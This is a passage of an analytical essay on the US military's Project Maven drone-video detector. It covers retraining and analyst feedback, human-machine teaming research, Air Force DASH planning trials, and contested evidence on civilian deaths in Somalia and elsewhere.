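By December 2017, people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for Maven, and the team wanted a million by the end of January, according to Allen (2017). While the labelling continued, the developers gave early versions to people who knew drone video and made corrections when those users complained.

The Maven team first trained its software on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but the place where it first deployed the software looked different. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven, said a new location might have extra scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. The team revised the algorithm six times in about eight days, and the share of objects it identified correctly rose from about 60% to about 80%, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence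 Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017).

That article places the deployment in the Middle East, but *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's 2026 review of Manson's book, places it in Somalia. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018) describes about six updates in five days in Africa, where the software had arrived that same December. These accounts probably describe the same episode. If so, the team used footage from Somalia to improve the detector, but not for its initial training.

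The 80% figure came from the programme itself. Kraus, drawing on the book, writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong even after operators had begun to find the software useful. The two figures may measure different things, such as how often the software named objects correctly and how often it drew boxes around them correctly. A good score over scrubland also doesn't mean the software will score well over a city.

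Developers have sometimes retrained algorithms very quickly. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms were poorly suited to snow and tanks. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson recounts how US staff called companies such as Microsoft and Amazon for better ones. The companies retrained their algorithms overnight, with new examples that included images of the Russian armoured column heading for Kyiv.

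The 18th Airborne Corps normally worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release, timed to coincide with exercises. Probasco reports that soldiers once noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and developers then improved it for different conditions. A separate contractor, the MORSE Corporation, set up continuous testing.

NGA has since put much more money into labelling. In 2024 it planned to spend more than $700 million on it, according to Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country's largest data-labeling effort* (2024). NGA also wants to turn the observations that analysts already record into training labels, and to get more analyst feedback to models. This suggests that the process for getting analysts' feedback into the training data still needs work. Public accounts don't give the number of rejected boxes that reach a training set.

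### What analysts' clicks leave out

Even if every click reached the developers, they would learn about the detector's false flags but not its misses. In the earlier worked example, a careful analyst would send back 92 confirmations and 495 rejections, but nothing about the eight launchers the detector didn't box. Retraining on this feedback alone would probably reduce false flags, but it could leave the number of misses unchanged or even increase it.

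A careless analyst could make the next version of the detector worse. If the analyst rejected only half of the false flags, about 248 harmless objects would go back to the developers labelled as launchers, along with the 92 real ones. Nearly three quarters of the "launchers" in the new training data would then be mislabelled, and the detector could learn the mistakes that automation bias led the analyst to make. Developers can prevent this by having other people label the images again, which is a good reason to pay for labelling even when analysts' clicks provide labels for free.

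### Models that troops build themselves

Maven's early interface had a button marked "Train AI", which let users start retraining an algorithm. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, who worked on the programme, told a conference in 2018 that the software was like a young airman who needs time to understand the mission. The team would field software that was 80% capable and expect to retrain it from the first day. Floyd also wanted soldiers and airmen to write their own algorithms.

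A more ambitious attempt was GAMBLER, a prototype that NGA and the 18th Airborne Corps tested near Fort Bragg, North Carolina, from 5 to 8 May 2025 with a national laboratory and a technology company. GAMBLER finds objects in unclassified video and still images and sends the results to handheld devices. It can also train new models in the field during operations, according to Defense Daily's *NGA, Army Unit Test AI-Based System For Locating And Identifying Objects*. An NGA official told Defense One that troops were building models from what their drones and hand-held sensors picked up.

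If troops kept seeing a launcher under an unfamiliar kind of camouflage net, they could label some pictures of it and train a detector without waiting for the next release. NGA called the test a success, and AFCEA's *NGA Deals AI Hand With GAMBLER* describes how the agency began handing the system over to the armed services. But there are no public figures for how accurate the field-built models were or how many labelled pictures they needed.

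It also matters who builds the software. According to CBN News' *Drones, Data, and the Soldiers Rewriting Warfare*, Pennsylvania National Guard officer Ryan Giallonardo developed a model for finding downed drones. But Giallonardo specialises in software and data science in civilian life, and most units can't count on having someone with those skills. In another Army project, engineers at a research centre adapted their target-recognition software for drones using feedback from an operational unit, ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports.

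### Does being retrained count as adjusting to a partner?

In 2024 Admiral Whitworth, then NGA's director, called the arrangement "very much a team between humans and machines", in which people teach an "entry level analyst, known as a model". Human recruits also learn from instructors before they meet their colleagues, and can still be members of a team. If a detector stops flagging tankers after retraining, the analyst benefits however the change came about.

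The comparison with a recruit no longer holds after training. A new airman sits beside a particular analyst and learns what that analyst cares about. Developers usually release one version of a detector to many users, so an analyst in Europe may get a model changed by corrections from the Middle East. The new model may suit that analyst less well than the old one.

The detector can also stop improving for reasons unrelated to its users. After Google's Maven contract ended in 2019, the team kept using Google's algorithms and had another company maintain them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work, according to Kraus.

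Most of the adjusting in Maven therefore takes place between analysts and developers, who respond to each other through each new version of the software. Probasco describes the "coevolution" of technology and procedures, and observed company engineers working beside soldiers, teaching them the system and noting what frustrated them. This mutual adjustment seems to have worked well, but it resembles how a good toolmaker works with customers.

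GAMBLER brings people and machine closer to mutual adjustment because the people who need the model can change it, but the model changes only when they decide to train it. To adjust to the analyst in a stronger sense, a detector would have to respond to the analyst during the work. For example, if the analyst rejected fifty tanker detections in the morning, the detector might score similar objects lower in the afternoon and notify the analyst of the change.

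### How users change

The special operators in Somalia who had stopped using Maven's first software gradually learned where it could help. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps also began as sceptics and gained confidence through experience, but later switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. This is healthy, because their reliance rose and fell with the software's performance.

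In other accounts, reliance seems only to rise. One officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Peter Layton writes in a RUSI commentary that Israeli personnel quickly grew to trust Lavender. These accounts don't give the software's accuracy at the time, so the officer's speed may have been justified. No published study appears to have followed the same military analysts for months and compared their reliance with the software's changing accuracy.

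According to Manson, Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, argued that using AI on the battlefield before it was reliable was the only way to improve it and to give a new generation of fighters the trust and know-how to use it. The record partly supports this, since the team discovered problems with unfamiliar scrub and bad weather when it deployed the software. But people who live near the targets bear part of the risk of using the software before it is reliable.

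Armies also reorganise their work around the software. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said that one decision in an exercise in Morocco took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A targeting cell of about 20 people, like the 18th Airborne Corps', cannot easily return to methods that needed 2,000 people if an enemy jams the network or the detector fails in new terrain.

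People may also lose skills, and the best evidence of this comes from aviation. *Architectural Framework for Exploring Adaptive Human-Machine Teaming Options in Simulated Dynamic Environments* (2018) points out that pilots' flying skills erode when automation does most of the flying, which makes it risky for them to take over in an emergency.

It is reasonable to expect something similar in image analysis, though there seems to be no direct evidence. Floyd said the programme didn't want airmen to "have to stare and count anymore". Staring is tedious, but it gives analysts practice at finding objects that nobody has marked, a skill they would need if the detector stopped working. A unit could have its analysts regularly search some unflagged footage and compare their results over time. These searches would also give developers examples of launchers the detector had missed, which ordinary clicks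 can't provide.

### Does machine advice draw armies towards attrition?

Layton suspects that software could change how whole armies fight. Manoeuvre warfare uses surprise to create panic, so that the enemy loses the will to resist, while in positional warfare an army holds ground that the enemy has to attack and destroys the enemy's troops and equipment faster than they can be replaced. Layton thinks AI can't grasp qualitative matters such as an enemy's will, but it can easily count destroyed tanks. Officers who rely on its advice may therefore drift towards attrition without noticing.

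Layton offers two examples. Ukraine's forces began using the Delta platform widely in 2023, when the war turned positional. In Gaza, Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, and low-ranking fighters, who were easier to find quickly than senior commanders, came to dominate the target lists.

Layton calls the Ukrainian link "conceivable, but unprovable". Minefields, prepared defences and cheap drones could all have slowed the armies without any influence from Delta. The Gaza example is a little stronger because it includes a mechanism. If software finds one kind of target more easily, an army that strikes whatever is on its list will mostly strike that kind. But commanders decided how many low-ranking fighters to attack, and they might have made the same choice with a slower system.

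The claim that AI can handle only quantities is also out of date. A language model can discuss an enemy commander's likely fears, though its advice may be poor. Researchers could test the conjecture by giving similar groups of officers the same war game, with and without decision support, and comparing their plans. If the groups with decision support chose attrition more often, that would be evidence that people had adjusted to the machine in a way no one intended.

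### Designs in which both sides change

In adaptive automation, the division of work between human and machine changes with the circumstances. *Architectural Framework for Exploring Adaptive Human-Machine Teaming Options in Simulated Dynamic Environments* describes a team that reorganises itself to keep the human's mental workload manageable. Such a team needs information about the user, which Maven's detector lacks. The Pilot's Associate, which the Pentagon's research agency sponsored from 1983 to 1992, was one of the earliest serious attempts at human-machine teaming. It began as four cooperating programs that planned the mission, planned tactics, assessed the situation and checked the aircraft's condition. The technology eventually went into the Apache helicopter.

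A flagging system could adapt by changing its threshold. In the earlier example, software that switched to the higher threshold when an analyst fell behind would cut flags by 70% but miss 17 more launchers. An analyst who didn't know about the switch might think fewer flags meant the area had become safer.

The same paper uses the Lion Air crash of October 2018 to show what can happen when a machine responds to its sensors but not to its human partners. An automatic system with faulty sensor readings pushed the aircraft's nose down more than two dozen times in 11 minutes, while the pilots struggled to bring it back up. Their repeated corrections were a strong sign that something was wrong, but the system kept pushing the nose down, and all 189 people on board died.

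In co-learning, the person and the machine go beyond dividing up the work and learn from each other over time. In an experiment published in 2025, van den Bosch and colleagues added learning exercises to a search-and-rescue task that people did with a robot. The exercises improved people's understanding of the robot, but this didn't necessarily improve the team's performance.

Maathuis and Cools cite that experiment in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (October 2025) and propose their own model. In it, the software's authority changes with conditions, people supervise the software at several levels, and each side explains its reasoning to the other. People and software make decisions jointly and attach a confidence level to each proposal. If the software gave the truck a 60% chance of being a launcher and the analyst was 90% sure it was a tanker, the decision would lean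 towards the analyst's judgement. That makes sense only if past results show that both confidence levels are reliable.

The model follows six quantities over time: human expertise, AI competence, shared awareness, trust, the AI's authority and the human's workload. An equation describes how fast each one changes. For authority it is

rate of change of authority = k₁ × trust + k₂ × shared awareness − k₃ × uncertainty.

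Maathuis and Cools tested the model by simulating one invented case, in which a planning cell has an hour to decide whether a cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences would be proportionate. They set trust at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. The equation gives 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the software's authority rises at first. In the simulation, expertise and competence grew for half an hour, then trust collapsed and authority fell with it. The proportionality score was positive for only 44% of the hour, so the model recommended delaying, replanning or abandoning the strike.

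Maathuis and Cools take this as evidence that the model works, partly because it withdrew authority under uncertainty, in line with military doctrine. But they had written that tendency into the equations. The simulation involved no officers and no working decision support system, so it can't show how real people's trust would change.

A simulation can show the consequences of its assumptions, and some of these look wrong. Under the stated policy, authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes. Yet if uncertainty jumped from 0.35 to 1 at the start, the equation would give 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.25, or about 0.02, so authority would still rise slowly. The model also makes the military advantage of the attack depend partly on the software's authority, but disabling an air-defence network would be worth about as much to the attacker whether people or software planned the attack.

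### Testing software that keeps changing

Software that changes during use is harder to certify, because the version that passed the test may no longer be the one running. Testers can measure a fixed detector's errors once and warn users about them, but if the detector changes every night, yesterday's warning may be out of date. Two units could also end up with detectors that have the same name but behave differently.

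One response is to approve the way a programme changes its models. NGA's accreditation scheme partly does this by evaluating "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures", as Whitworth put it in Via Satellite (2024). But accreditation can be slow. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day process for validating companies' vision models. A process that long would have delayed the overnight updates for Ukraine until after the snow had melted.

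Keeping the old version is risky too when it has never been trained on snow. A sensible compromise would be to let developers or troops train a new version at any time, but compare it with the old one on a fixed set of images before anyone relies on it. The unit would keep the old version in case the new one failed, and tell analysts what had changed. The unit could also give the software more freedom to order flags than to leave objects unmarked, because an analyst can recover more easily from a bad order than from a missing box.

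This works less well for models that troops build in the field, because the troops may have few test images. Suppose a new detector finds 18 of the 20 launchers in a unit's test pictures. Its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. If it found 180 of 200, the range would narrow to between 85% and 93%, but few units will have 200 pictures of local launchers to spare for testing. Checks on soldiers' own software have also sometimes come late. DefenseScoop reports that VECTOR, a soldier-made tool that offered help with promotion boards, was available before the Army withdrew it for a compliance review.

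A team changes even when its software is frozen, because the users keep changing. Analysts who reviewed every box during certification in March may be accepting most of them without review by June. A unit would therefore need to test its people and software together at regular intervals, even if the code had not changed.

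## Whether people and machine together do better than either alone

A unit that tests its analysts and software together needs to compare the result with how each does alone. If an analyst and the software together label 90% of trucks correctly, that is a good result when the analyst alone labels 80% correctly and the software alone 75%, but a poor one when the software alone labels 95% correctly.

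Supporters of teaming usually say that people and machines have complementary strengths, which implies that the pair should do better than either alone. People who call the software a tool only need to show that its user does better with it than without it. An army might also keep a person in charge for legal or moral reasons, even if the machine alone scored higher.

### Three scores on one measure

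Let H be the score of people working alone, M the score of the machine alone, and P the score of the pair, all on the same cases and the same measure, with higher scores better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use two terms for the possible results:

- Augmentation: P is higher than H.
- Synergy: P is higher than both H and M.

A lot depends on the measure. In the earlier worked example, a detector scanned 10,000 objects, 100 of them real targets, and produced 587 flags. Suppose an analyst has time to look at 587 objects, recognises 95% of the targets among them and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. Without the software, the analyst looks at 587 objects picked at random. With it, the analyst looks at the 587 flags. (The figures are again invented, and they assume that the analyst and the detector make their mistakes independently.)

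| | Targets found, of 100 | False alarms | Share of reported targets that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 6 | 29 | 16% |
| Software alone | 92 | 495 | 16% |
| Analyst with software | 87 | 25 | 78% |

The pair shows synergy on the share of reported targets that are real, where it does far better than either alone. But the software alone finds five more targets, because the analyst rejects a few real ones, so the pair shows only augmentation on targets found. A unit planning strikes would probably care more about the false alarms, while a unit under rocket fire might care more about the misses. Either unit should choose its measure before the test, since someone who picks it afterwards can often report a success whatever the results were.

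### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for people alone, machines alone, and the two together. These gave 370 comparisons, which the researchers converted to standard deviations so they could combine them. On average, pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

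The average combines two opposite patterns. When people alone were better than the AI, pairs beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, pairs fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

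Pairs also did worse when choosing from fixed options than when creating something, such as a text. An analyst who accepts or rejects the label "launcher" is choosing from fixed options. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an analyst does with a flag. The results are therefore a reason for caution about the confirmation step in particular.

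The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. They obtained 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also scored the AI alone, the pairs scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves, but the results agree in direction with those of the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

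Both analyses are slightly biased against the human-machine pairs. They compare each pair with the person or the machine alone, whichever scored higher, and luck tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores. This bias probably explains only part of the gap.

In some experiments, though, people and machine together did better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model decided how much stock to order, starting from a conventional algorithm's recommendation. The pair scored about 10% higher than the better of the two alone. In Rebensky and colleagues' experiment, which was closer to military work, people who confirmed or changed the drones' labels identified more targets than either people or drones did alone.

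### When a reviewer improves on the machine

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the conditions for synergy from who corrects whose mistakes. For a pair to beat the machine, it has to fix more of the machine's errors than it adds. If M is the share of cases the machine gets right, c the share of its errors that the pair corrects, and s the share of its correct answers that the pair spoils, then

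P − M = (1 − M) × c − M × s.

Suppose a human reviewer corrects half of a machine's errors. If the machine is right 75% of the time, these corrections add 12.5 percentage points to its accuracy, and the pair does better than the machine alone as long as the reviewer spoils fewer than one in six of the correct answers. If the machine is right 97% of the time, the corrections add only 1.5 points, and the reviewer must spoil fewer than about one correct answer in 65. A more accurate machine is therefore harder for the same reviewer to improve on.

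Campagner and colleagues also examined seven clinical cases and found that people intervened less to correct the AI when it was much stronger than they were, which they call a "dominance trap". Despite automation bias, people and AI could still do better together than either alone if they made different mistakes. An analyst who can consult a radar image or an intercepted radio signal has information that an image detector lacks, and should therefore make different mistakes from the detector. This is one of the better reasons to expect an analyst and a flagging system to do better together, provided the analyst has time to check those other sources.

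Dividing the work between people and AI may also help. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave them separate parts of a task, too few to establish a gain. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, measured against both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone, although the studies may have differed in other ways. Maven divides the work roughly this way, with the software searching and the analyst judging.

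The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that one party can't do alone. Watching all the drone video is such a task, because no team of analysts could do it. For footage nobody would otherwise see, analysts with a detector almost certainly do better than analysts alone. The experiments are better evidence on whether an analyst's review improves on the detector's labels than on whether the detector is worth having.

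It is also uncertain how far laboratory results apply to an operations room. All 76 studies in O'Neill and colleagues' review were simulations. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers into five kinds of team and doubted that findings from one kind hold for another. In one paper, a person and a facial recognition system decide who may enter a building. In another, two people and an AI fly reconnaissance missions. The first task is much more like checking flags than the second. Evidence from medicine, where AI also marks images for experts, is closer to real work. A review that Kargarnovin and colleagues cite found that AI often improves clinicians' performance but that "strong complementarity" is rare.

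### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has run its own comparisons in a series called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each two-week trial in Las Vegas, software developers build tools for battle managers and test them in simulated combat. The tools propose plans, so they are closer to the part of Maven that ranks weapons for a strike, and the trials provide no evidence about finding trucks in images.

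During DASH 3 in September 2025, participants from the United States, Canada and Britain had to devise courses of action, such as a bomber's route together with the refuelling aircraft and jamming it would need. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable.

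In the terms above, 48% is H and 97% is the highest M among the entries from seven development teams. Henley gives no P. Picking the best of several systems also favors the machine, because the winner may have been partly lucky. A fair comparison would use the average score for both or the best score for both, but Henley reports neither the average system's score nor the best crew's.

The missing figure, the share of viable plans that people and software produce together, could be higher or lower than the software's 97%. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. If officers repaired the flawed plans, the pair may have done better than the software alone. But even if they repaired every flawed plan, they would have lost that advantage by spoiling more than about 3% of the good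 ones. People who produce viable plans only half the time may struggle to tell good plans from flawed ones that reliably, though judging a plan is often easier than writing one.

People had to announce the effects of bad weather by hand during the trial, because the simulation couldn't fully include them. Weather had already caused trouble that summer in DASH 2, which tested matching weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who helped lead the series, said the software had not always produced viable plans. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor despite cloud. He also thought two weeks was too short to build in proper checks. In DASH 3, the organisers watched for invented or irrelevant output and observed none.

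The general said the software took about eight seconds in DASH 2, while people took 16 minutes, and that it produced ten options to their three. The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), claims the software produced 30 times as many options as people alone, so the two figures are probably based on different ways of counting. The official account also says the software was about as accurate as people.

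Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 300 would need 50 minutes, three times as long as people took to write their own. In practice the officer would look only at the few solutions the software ranked highest, so a good one ranked 200th would not help.

Follow-up trials in 2026 added evidence about speed and workload. One, MASH, tested how well tools from earlier trials worked together (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that the Air Force observed faster decisions. The latest DASH exercise put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. Elizabeth Frost, who leads DASH at the Air Force's research laboratory,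 said afterwards that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's attention, according to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Officers might then check plans more carefully, or commanders might give them more plans to check.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's productivity comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The larger cell had a reputation as the most efficient in US military history, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes.

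This compares 20 people using Maven in an exercise with people in a war two decades earlier, who had the computers and communications of 2003. No second group of 20 attempted the exercises without Maven, so nobody can separate its contribution from that of everything else that had improved. The 20 also relied on people outside the cell, including those who had labelled images and trained the models. Even so, these other factors are unlikely to account for all of a hundredfold difference in staff, so the comparison is good evidence that Maven saves labour.

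The war with Iran raised the pace much further. CSIS writes that the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets was ten times what was possible before the platform existed. Brian Hudson, in a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, says Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes.

None of these numbers measures accuracy, and a faster force can make more mistakes even as its error rate falls. A force that makes 100 strikes a day and hits the wrong target in 2% of them makes two mistakes a day. If better software halves the error rate but the force now makes 1,000 strikes a day, it makes ten. A faster campaign may end sooner and so produce fewer mistakes in total, but supporters would have to show this by counting mistakes over the whole war.

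The strike on the girls' school in Minab is the campaign's gravest known error, and it seems to have begun with the records used in targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that the site was a school, and flaws in the military's target databases. Some targeting experts hope that software could flag the military's mistakes by comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps and referring anything odd to a person. Unlike a launcher detector, this would slow some strikes down.

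*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the Minab strike with earlier US strikes, including one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people. That was two years before Project Maven began, so people can make such errors without it, and one strike isn't enough evidence to tell whether Maven makes them more or less common. Hudson proposes borrowing the "error budget" from software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new versions once its service has failed more than an agreed amount. Armed forces could do something similar with strikes, but they would first have to count their errors and publish a limit.

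### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published one of the few analyses to look for Maven's effect on civilians. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Maven reached US special forces at the Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, and the analysis compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, and deaths per strike are calculated from them.

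| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine of 64 to about 32 of 153, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

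Much else changed in Somalia at the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes. US forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

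It is also unclear how much the software contributed to the strikes. According to Katrina Manson, analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first algorithms, so Maven may have had little influence for part of the period. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and the Intercept article itself acknowledges that this makes firm conclusions almost impossible.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the figures. The headline suggests that Maven increased harm, but the figures don't show that either. A stronger study would compare Somalia with a country where the US had loosened its rules in the same way but had not yet introduced Maven.

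A Palantir spokesperson replied that the technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article includes no response from the Pentagon. Even if the technology makes each strike somewhat safer for civilians, it could lead to more deaths overall by helping troops find more targets and so carry out more strikes. Shabibi notes that finding more targets was one of Maven's goals. The vehicle near Barisha, which people had missed, may be an example of a target found this way.

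### No way of knowing

On one night in February 2024, the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When reporters asked whether AI had been involved, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of it, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

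If that is right, the military can't calculate Maven's effect on civilians any better than Airwars can. Simple record-keeping would fix this. For each target, the platform could store whether a person or the software found it first, what score the software gave it, who confirmed it and what investigators found after the strike. With a few thousand records, analysts could compare the error rates for targets found first by people and those found first by the software, though they would have to adjust for the software being used on different kinds of target.

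A unit could get a clearer answer before deployment by replaying old footage in which it already knows what every object was. One group of analysts would search the footage without the detector, another would use it, and the detector would also run by itself, all with the same time limit and the same measure. The footage would have to contain as few real targets as a typical day does, or false alarms would look rarer than they are. For planning, the Air Force may already have the data to make this comparison. The final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared the quality of people's decisions with and without the software, and the Air Force also scored the software by itself. It has not yet published the score for people using the software.
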